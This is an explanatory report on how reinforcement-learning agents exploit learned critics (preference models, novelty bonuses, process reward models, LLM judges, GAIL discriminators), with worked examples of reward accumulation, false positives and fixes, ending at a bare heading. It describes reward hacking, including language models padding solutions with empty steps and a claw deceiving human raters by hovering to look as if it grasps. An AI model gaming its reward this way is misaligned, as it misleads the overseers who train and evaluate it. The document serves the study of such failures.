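# How agents exploit positive rewards from learned and language-model critics, and which fixes work

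## What does it mean for an agent to exploit a critic?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the *agent*, acts in an environment such as a video game, a robot's surroundings or a conversation. It receives numerical rewards for its actions, and over many attempts training shifts its behaviour towards actions that led to higher rewards. For some tasks, a developer can write the reward as a rule, such as one point for winning a chess game and none for losing. For many others, nobody knows how to write the rule, or the rule gives a reward so rarely that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Developers then often use a second trained model to assign rewards.

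In this report, a *critic* is any learned model whose judgments the agent receives as reward. (Actor-critic training algorithms also contain a network called a critic, but it predicts future reward and doesn't give any.) An agent exploits a critic when it raises the reward it gets from the critic without doing the work the developer wanted.

### A robot, a key and a door

Suppose a robot in a locked room has to find a key, pick it up, unlock the door and leave. At each step the robot is in some situation, its *state*, and takes an action such as turning, rolling forward or gripping. The robot's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks the action, and training changes this rule. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot reaches a *terminal state*, here the far side of the door, or hits a step limit. The robot receives no more reward after the episode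 ends.

Training pushes up the *return*, the total reward over an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the 20th step adds about 0.83 to the return, and the same reward on the 100th step adds about 0.37. If leaving is the only thing rewarded, a robot therefore gets a higher return by leaving sooner.

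Researchers study a grid-puzzle version of this task, called DoorKey, that rewards the agent only for leaving. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of zero for the key and the door, and 1 − 0.9 × *t*/*t*max for reaching the goal after *t* steps, where *t*max is the step limit. A quick exit therefore earns nearly 1, and an exit at the step limit earns 0.1. This is the *task reward*, which the environment itself gives after checking that the task is done.

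A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that a developer adds to guide learning. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) introduces a version of DoorKey that gives the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Each step towards the current target adds 0.01 and each step away subtracts 0.01, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

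The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy as the model itself, and an episode as one complete response. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because responses have finite length. Discounting then gives the model no incentive to finish sooner.

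### Why developers use learned critics

A long-standing piece of advice is to reward an agent only for achieving the goal. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning. They warn that a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

But an agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. The dungeon game NetHack is harder still. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can easily detect a win there, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game's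 score, which also rises when they kill monsters and collect gold. As the textbook warned, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Rewards are also scarce for language models working through long problems, because the chance of sampling a fully correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps, as Yang and colleagues observe.

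Other tasks have no mechanical check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can recognise success at these tasks but would struggle to write it as a function of the robot's sensors. Training also takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score directly. Christiano and colleagues instead collected human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and trained a model to supply the rest. Such a critic saves human effort, but it also creates a danger, because most of the agent's training relies on the model's guesses about what a person would have said.

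### What the four kinds of critic compute

A **novelty bonus** rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. When there are few enough states to count, the bonus can be 1/*n* or 1/√*n* for a state the agent has visited *n* times. Large environments have too many states to count, so Burda and colleagues use a prediction error instead. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns from the agent's experience to predict those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The error tends to be large for observations unlike any the second network has trained on. In the robot's room, the bonus for an unexplored corner would be large on the first visit and very small by the hundredth.

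A **preference model** starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their model scores each moment of a clip, adds the scores up, and converts the totals for clips A and B into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

If A's total is one point higher, the predicted chance that A is chosen is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so comparing clips of equal length can't determine which score should count as zero. Adding a constant to every score would leave those predictions unchanged, but it would change how much reward the agent gets by staying in the episode longer. Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to an average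 of zero. Preference models for chat work the same way, but they compare whole responses instead of clips.

A **process reward model** grades each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label about 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions and trained a model to predict whether each step is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a way to label steps without people. A model continues from a step many times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer.

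Lightman and colleagues used their model only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so an extra step could never raise the score. Reinforcement learning usually adds rewards instead, so an extra step with a positive score always raises the total.

An **LLM judge** is a language model instructed to grade responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a *rubric*, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria specific to the question. In one variant, the judge answers yes or no on every criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. If an essential criterion has weight 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, a response that misses only the important one earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In another variant,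 the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

### Reward accumulation and false positives

*Reward hacking* is the general term for getting a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) defines it using a proxy reward, which training maximises, and a true reward, which measures the actual task and is often unavailable. A policy hacks the proxy when it exploits loopholes in it rather than solving the task.

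When an agent exploits a critic, the training algorithm is working correctly, because it is meant to find a policy with a high return and has found one. Dharna and colleagues say the NetHack agents were "simply maximizing the feedback provided to them". A better algorithm may well find the loophole sooner.

The robot can exploit a critic in two different ways. Suppose a critic receives images of the room from a single camera. It gives a reward of 0.2 each time it detects the robot lifting the key, and 1 when it detects that the robot has left the room, at which point the episode ends. A robot that does the task as intended lifts the key at step 8, leaves at step 20 and receives a total reward of 1.2, ignoring discounting.

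One robot exploits the critic through *reward accumulation*. It lifts the key, sets it down, backs off and lifts it again, receiving a reward of 0.2 every four steps. Over an episode of 200 steps, it collects just under 10. The critic judges each event correctly, since the robot really does lift the key every time. The return is high because the robot collects the same reward repeatedly and never ends the episode.

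Another robot rolls behind a cupboard at step 5, where the camera can't see it. The critic scores the room as empty, so the robot receives a reward of 1 even though it never left. This is a *false positive*, a high score for behaviour that does not meet the goal. The robot doesn't need to repeat the behaviour to get the reward, and the episode may be short and look efficient.

Dharna and colleagues document real cases of both. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the course but scored on average 20% more than human players. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and struck again. Both rewards came from game rules rather than a learned critic, but the agents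 repeated rewarded events in a loop, as the robot did with the key, and they really did hit the targets and units each time.

The false positive comes from an experiment that trained a robot claw on human judgments. The claw was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

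Distinguishing these failures matters because a fix for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.06 from the robot's reward for every step. The robot no longer gains from the loop with the key, which now incurs 0.24 in penalties for each 0.2 earned. But the penalty also makes hiding more rewarding than exiting honestly. Before, the honest exit earned 1.2 and hiding behind the cupboard earned 1. Now hiding, which takes five steps, still earns 0.70, while the honest exit, which takes twenty, earns nothing. Faking a result is often quicker than achieving it, so a penalty on time can favour faking. A second camera behind the cupboard would expose the hiding robot but wouldn't stop the loop, because the loop involves no misjudgment to correct.

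The two can also occur together. A language model might pad its solution with empty steps that a process reward model wrongly scores as useful progress. Each of these scores is a false positive, and together they increase the total reward. The room for accumulation depends on when the critic gives rewards. A judge that gives one score to a finished response leaves little room, whereas a novelty bonus or a step-by-step grader can reward the agent many times before the end.

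The literature usually classifies reward hacking differently. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploitation of learned rewards, exploitation of test suites, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglect of unmeasured qualities, and it argues against combining these into a single rate. Both schemes sort cases by where the weakness is. Neither separates deserved rewards from undeserved ones, although that distinction determines whether the fix is a time penalty or a better camera.

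### The critic as a supplement and as the only reward

Some systems add the critic's reward to a task reward. Burda and colleagues write the total as *r* = *e* + *i*, where *e* is the game's reward and *i* is the novelty bonus. In other systems, the critic supplies the whole reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents that never saw the game's own score, and Gunjal and colleagues used the judge's score as the only reward on medical and scientific questions. The same critic can serve in either role. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, and these agents still found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Their game scores also rose, up to a point, because collecting keys opens the way to new rooms. Once interacting with objects became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue.

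A task reward deters the robot from one failure far more than from the other. If a sensor on the door gives a reward of 1 for a real exit, leaving earns 2.2 while hiding behind the cupboard still earns 1, so the false exit is no longer competitive. Without the sensor, nothing in the training signal marks the false exit as false. Even with the sensor, the loop with the key earns just under 10, more than leaving does. A task reward protects against accumulation only if it is large enough relative to the critic's rewards along the way.

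Language-model developers often combine final-answer checks with learned critics because their strengths are complementary. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for a correct final answer as sparse, but reliable and hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy. Process reward models give denser feedback but, because they are learned, are open to bias and hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites the Qwen2.5-Math models as an example of simply adding a trained reward model's score to a right-or-wrong reward for the answer. Posterior GRPO, a method for training models to write code, is stricter. It rewards the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct, so good-looking reasoning that leads to a broken program earns nothing from the critic.

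Such a condition is only as reliable as the check behind it. The egg, the table and most open-ended writing have no such check, so the condition can't be used and the whole reward has to come from the critic.

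## Why does steady approval teach an agent not to finish?

An agent that receives a little approval at every step gives up future approval by finishing, because finishing ends the episode. Whether finishing is still worthwhile depends on the size of the approval, the reward for finishing and the discount factor.

### The break-even rule

Put the robot from the locked room in front of the open door. It can leave now for a reward of *G*, or stay and receive a bonus of *b* on every step. If it stays for ever, its return is

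$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Staying therefore beats leaving whenever

$$b > (1-\gamma)\,G$$

With γ = 0.99 and *G* = 1, any per-step bonus above 0.01 makes staying worth more than leaving. A bonus of 0.02 makes staying worth 2, twice as much as leaving.

The same condition holds if the robot only delays leaving. By waiting one step it gains *b*, but the value of leaving falls from *G* to γ*G*, a loss of (1−γ)*G*. If waiting is worthwhile now, it will be just as worthwhile on the next step. A step limit doesn't change this, so the best policy under one is to collect bonuses and leave at the last possible step.

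The threshold falls as γ rises, from 0.1 at γ = 0.9 to 0.001 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the value of finishing, so any positive bonus is enough to keep the agent from finishing. Developers set γ close to 1 so that distant rewards can influence the agent, but this also lets small bonuses keep it from finishing. Raising *G* raises the threshold only in proportion. At γ = 0.99, finishing has to be worth more than 50 to outweigh a bonus of 0.5 per step.

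The bonus doesn't have to arrive on every step either. If a loop takes *k* steps and earns one bonus, the threshold is roughly (1−γ^*k*)*G*. For the robot that lifts the key every four steps, the threshold is about 0.04, and its bonus was 0.2. The rule only identifies which policy has the higher return, though, and a training algorithm may not find that policy.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

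One of the earliest known cases involves a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how an agent learned to balance it. At each step the agent measured the bicycle's tilt and handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it learned to stay upright.

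In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it could earn reward while heading towards the goal and lose nothing on the way back.

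Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a row of positions. Every move earns −1, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so each trip back and forth earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this trip enough times will earn more than any reward for finishing. The −1 per move was already a time penalty, but it was too small to cancel the bonus.

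Neither reward came from a learned model. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping rewards that are not potential-based, so they need not cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state. Training doesn't ensure that a learned critic's scores cancel out either.

### Human trainers who mostly praise

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found such loops in models of human approval. A person watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. A model learned to predict this feedback, and its predictions became the agent's reward.

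In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 human trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Several of them were praising Tetris agents that could barely clear a line. Knox and Stone call a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero a *positive circuit*. If the reward averages 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, following the loop forever is worth about 50.

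They first tested 19 trainers' models on mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For each model, they trained agents with a range of discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, the agent failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit with all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Many agents at γ = 1 performed well early in training and then suddenly got worse. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where it considered only the next reward.

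The trainers in that test had originally taught agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents live to cross a 30-square grid, with each agent using one of five discount factors. Success again fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far too large to be due to chance. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, and one is enough for an agent to exploit. Even among trainers who had punished more than they rewarded, half produced models with a positive circuit.

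### Imitating an expert without finishing

*Adversarial imitation learning* uses another kind of critic, which rewards an agent for resembling an expert. The developer first records an expert doing the task. A network called the *discriminator* then estimates the probability, *D*, that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives more reward when *D* is higher. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to distinguish the agent from the expert and improving the agent's ability to pass for the expert.

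In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a common choice of reward is

$$r = -\ln(1-D)$$

This reward is never negative. It is 0 when the discriminator classifies the action as the agent's with full confidence, 0.693 when it gives even odds, and higher as *D* approaches 1.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show what can go wrong in a world with only three states: 1, 2 and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. An agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator compares how often each move appears in the two sets of behaviour:

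| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping agent's moves | *D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

$$\text{Expert: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{Loop: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 \approx 2.44$$

The looping path earns more than the path it is supposed to imitate. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base rescales all the rewards equally, so the loop wins either way.)

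This is reward accumulation without a false positive, because the discriminator correctly gives no reward for the backward move, which the expert never makes. But it doesn't penalise the move either, and moving back lets the agent repeat a move that does earn reward. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path would earn more than looping only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. Here it is 63%. With these rewards, γ would have to be below about 0.73 for the expert's path to earn more, which is far lower than developers normally use. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a similar limit for an idealised discriminator that gives every expert action the same reward and everything else zero. In that case, an agent that loops for ever earns at least as much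 as the expert once γ reaches 0.618.

### The hidden value of a finished episode

The example depends on an assumption about what happens after the agent reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning theory, an agent whose episode has ended stays forever in an *absorbing state*, where every step earns zero. This causes no trouble when a developer writes all the rewards with zero in mind. But a discriminator's rewards come from a formula, and the formula alone can determine whether zero is a good or bad score.

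The reward −ln(1−*D*) is never negative, so ending the episode, which earns zero from then on, is as bad as spending every remaining step on actions the expert would never take. Another common choice, ln *D*, is never positive, so an agent gains by ending the episode quickly, even by failing. A third formula, ln *D* − ln(1−*D*), can take either sign. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily tells the clumsy agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent may again learn to end the episode early.

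Kostrikov and colleagues' repair is to let the discriminator score the absorbing state as well. They add a marker to the description of each state, set to 1 if the episode has ended, and include these finished states in both the expert's data and the agent's. The return from the final step *T* becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_a)$$

where *r*(*s*ₐ) is the learned reward for being in the absorbing state. If experts usually finish, the discriminator learns that finishing is expert-like.

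Suppose the discriminator in the three-state world can't tell the expert's finished state from the agent's and scores it 0.693, while the other rewards stay the same. Moving from state 2 to the goal is now worth 1.1 plus 68.6 for everything afterwards, or 69.7. Going round the loop once more before finishing is worth only 69.0, because the reward for the extra lap doesn't make up for delaying the much larger reward for finishing.

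### How well the repair works

Kostrikov and colleagues first showed how much the sign of the reward alone can affect an agent's behavior. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolongs the episode and is also most of the task.

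The next experiments used tasks in which speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People in virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the always-positive reward and no score for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely. The full method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learned quickly. The comparison may not isolate the effect of scoring the absorbing state, because the published listing of DAC also replaces the always-positive reward with the formula that can be positive or negative.

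*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) confirms the bias in ordinary GAIL software. It turns the three-state example into two test tasks. In the first, every step earns +1, so the agent should keep moving between the first two states. In the second, every step earns −1, so the agent should end the episode at once. Two GAIL implementations matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random behaviour on the second. A third had the opposite bias. A developer who switches from one GAIL implementation to another could therefore turn an agent that never finishes into one that ends the episode too early.

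Jena and colleagues tested DAC on five small grid puzzles, including DoorKey. Reaching the goal ends the episode in all five, and failing also ends it in three. They compared DAC with the always-positive reward and with the formula that can take either sign, which they call *neutral*. A neutral reward can penalise the backward part of a loop instead of scoring it zero. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

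| Puzzle | Ways to end the episode | Always positive | DAC | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Reach the goal | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | Open any of four doors (only red is right) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | Open the blue door (red must come first) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | Reach the goal or touch lava | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

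Agents with the always-positive reward ran every puzzle to the time limit. DAC mostly fixed this, but in GoToDoor it did no better than opening a door at random. In DAC, every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so if that state carries a large reward, opening the wrong door earns nearly as much as opening the right one. Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, with a different training algorithm from the original, which may explain some of the shortfall.

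The neutral reward, which looks like the better fix here, did badly elsewhere. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated movement tasks. With one widely used training algorithm, the always-positive reward came close to the expert's score or exceeded it on all six, while the neutral reward scored about zero on three. Wang suggests that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than researchers had thought. Another possible explanation is the choice of tasks. The neutral reward failed on Hopper and two walking robots, where an agent has to stay on its feet to prolong the episode, so the always-positive reward's bias towards survival was present but useful.

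### Fixed and agent-controlled episode length

All these results depend on the agent being able to choose when the episode ends. Suppose a developer adds a constant *c* to every reward. Over an episode of *T* steps, the return rises by

$$c + \gamma c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If the episode length *T* is the same for every policy, adding a constant reward at each step raises every return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If the agent controls *T*, longer episodes gain more. For example, without discounting, a robot that is rewarded only for leaving the room, with a reward of 1, has a return of 1 if it leaves at step 20 and 0 if it stands still until step 200. Adding 0.02 per step raises those returns to 1.4 and 4, so standing still becomes the better policy.

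When a preference model is trained on clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how the clips compare, so training leaves that constant undetermined. This doesn't matter if every episode has the same length, but if lengths vary, the constant can determine whether the agent finishes.

Wang tested eight reward formulas, including positive, negative and neutral ones, on HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes all last the same number of steps. All eight scored between 1.09 and 1.11, where 1 is roughly the expert's level. But in Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the standard positive formula scored 1.01 and the standard negative one scored about zero.

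Fixed-length episodes also test more fairly what a critic has learned. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, an agent can succeed in some common test tasks even if the reward model learns only whether rewards should be positive or negative, because the rule for ending the episode supplies the rest of the information. Learning a reward for the absorbing state lets every algorithm use this hint equally but doesn't remove it. By default, the library blocks training of GAIL or preference-based agents on tasks with variable episode length. Christiano and colleagues also fixed the length of their episodes so that human feedback would be the agent's only guide.

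A developer can make every episode the same length by continuing to score the robot after it leaves the room, until step 200. Adding a constant to every step's reward then no longer favors staying, but the robot still may not leave. If the critic gives 0 per step outside the room and an average of 0.05 per step for playing with the key, the robot can still earn more by staying. The critic has to score the finished state at least as highly as the work that leads to it.

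Knox and Stone also tested a version of the task that continued after the agent reached the goal, sending it back to the start. Finishing then no longer cut the agent off from future approval. Success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99, where most agents had failed when reaching the goal ended the episode.

That success depended on an algorithm that re-evaluated every square of the small grid many times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updated the squares near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Squares that had already earned praise had higher estimated values than unvisited ones, which were still at zero, so the agent tended to stay where it had been praised.

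## How do novelty bonuses draw an agent away from its task?

A novelty bonus looks safer than steady approval because it should shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings. Suppose γ = 0.99, finishing the task earns a reward of 1, and the *n*th visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/*n*. After 100 visits, the bonus falls below the break-even level of 0.01, and the agent gains more by finishing than by coming back. A bonus of 1/√*n* takes 10,000 visits to fall that far. If a bonus stops shrinking while it is still above 0.01, the agent keeps gaining more by coming back than by finishing.

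### How a prediction error becomes a reward

*Curiosity*, as a technical term, usually means rewarding an agent for events that a model failed to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Their method uses two networks. One condenses each observation *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*). The other, the *forward model* *f*, takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts the list for the next observation. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

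$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Training then corrects *f* on the transitions the agent has just experienced. When the robot in the locked room first presses a light switch, *f* predicts a dark room, the room lights up, and the robot gets a large bonus. By the fiftieth press, *f* predicts the light and the bonus is close to zero, so the robot has more to gain from opening a drawer it hasn't opened before.

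Agents trained only on curiosity, without access to the score, outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the first network condensed the screen. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because designers build games so that players meet new things as they make progress. But curiosity doesn't always favour winning. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, with no reward for winning a point, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

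Random network distillation (RND), the two-network bonus from the first section, trains a predictor to match a fixed function of the current observation instead of predicting what happens next, so training can reduce the error. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mix of zeros and one other digit, and the predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the mix rose.

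In both studies, future bonuses keep counting after a game over, so dying doesn't end the agent's novelty bonuses the way finishing ended other agents' praise. The agent still tends to avoid dying, because dying returns it to an opening screen it can already predict. RND agents explored more rooms of Montezuma's Revenge under this rule. Burda and colleagues didn't extend the rule to the game's own score, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

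### The television that never becomes familiar

Prediction errors have four causes, according to Burda and colleagues: too few similar examples, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first reflects novelty. More experience cannot remove the error caused by randomness. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random each time the agent presses a button. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so each press gives a bonus of 0.25, the squared error. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a total discounted bonus of 25.

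Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. It combines false positives with reward accumulation. The agent receives a novelty bonus for each new picture, although it has nothing left to learn from the pictures, and it can collect that bonus on every step.

In 2018, Burda and colleagues built a noisy TV, then a common thought experiment, after seeing no sign of the effect in their curiosity experiments on games. They used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With a curiosity bonus added, they typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach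 the goal consistently after long enough training.

The problem also arose unplanned in Montezuma's Revenge, when Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous move at random, so near the boundary between two rooms, the forward model couldn't predict whether one more step would carry the agent across. The agent with this bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Its final mean score was 400, below the 2,497 of an agent with no novelty bonus and the 8,152 of RND. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, mention another natural case, in which the game's bushes were the source of noise for an agent learning to play Pokémon.

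### A noisy television in eight states

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example small enough to work through by hand. Eight states, S0 to S7, lie in a row. The agent starts at S0, and the only task reward is at S7. The agent can go left, go right or watch TV. Watching TV at S1 or S2 sends the agent to one of those two states with equal probability, and elsewhere it does nothing. An episode lasts 8 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

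The forward model predicts whichever next state has most often followed the same state and action. It learns any move left or right after one try, but its prediction for the TV is wrong half the time, however long the agent watches. The bonus is

$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lvert \text{predicted state} - \text{actual state} \rvert$$

where η is the curiosity weight. S1 and S2 are one apart, so each step of watching earns η/4 on average, or 1 when η is 4. An agent that steps to S1 and watches for the remaining seven steps collects a discounted total of about 5.7. Walking to S7 takes seven of the eight steps and earns no curiosity bonus once the model has learned the moves.

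When η was 4 or higher, the agent consistently ended up watching TV and collected almost none of the real reward. Even at S3, which is past the television, it estimated a higher value for turning back than for continuing.

Lidayan and colleagues then converted the bonus into a reward for changes in two scores, a form of potential-based shaping. One score measures how unfamiliar a state is to a fixed model. It is 0 at S0, 1 at S1 to S3, and 3 from S4 onwards. Each move earns γ times the new score, minus the old score. Moving between S1 and S2 earns 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05, and moving from S3 to S4 earns 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85. The other score tracks the best accuracy the forward model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. Watching TV can't keep raising that score, because the model can't get better at predicting a coin flip.

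Across 20 training runs, agents with the converted bonus didn't settle on the TV, and they learned to reach S7 sooner than agents with no bonus. Each of the two scores also helped on its own. The faster learning is weaker evidence than not settling on the TV, because Lidayan and colleagues wrote the fixed model by hand, and it rated the half of the row containing the reward as the most unfamiliar. In most environments, a developer wouldn't know that the unfamiliar states lay toward the reward.

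### Turning the bonus down

A simpler remedy is to multiply the bonus by a smaller weight. For the screen that shows 0 or 1, a weight below 0.04 brings the bonus of 0.25 under the break-even level of 0.01. But it also shrinks the bonus for real discoveries. On five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues used a curiosity weight of 0.01 without tuning it, and scores improved in four. Forbes and colleagues warn that lowering the weight until the distraction disappears may make the bonus less useful and generally doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the best.

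The discount factor works like a second weight, because a higher one makes a lasting bonus worth more. RND allows separate discount factors for the bonus and the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues greatly improved performance by raising the score's factor from 0.99 to 0.999, but raising the bonus's factor as well made performance worse, possibly in part because it made a lasting bonus worth ten times as much. Raising the bonus's factor did not hurt agents trained on the bonus alone.

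Other methods change the weight during training. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) starts it at 1 and lowers it by an equal amount each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so watching TV can't remain the best policy. But if the weight falls to zero over 10,000 episodes, watching TV in the example stays more rewarding than finishing the task until episode 9,600. An agent that still hasn't found the goal when the bonus reaches zero has almost nothing left to learn from.

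Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PIES and two methods that convert the bonus into potential-based form on Montezuma's Revenge, and none outperformed plain RND. They also describe EIPO, which raises the bonus's weight when the agent needs to explore and lowers it otherwise. EIPO needs extra networks and offers no guarantee about the best policy. All such schedules change the reward while the agent is learning from it. Bahrpeyma's (2026) survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

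### Better measures of novelty

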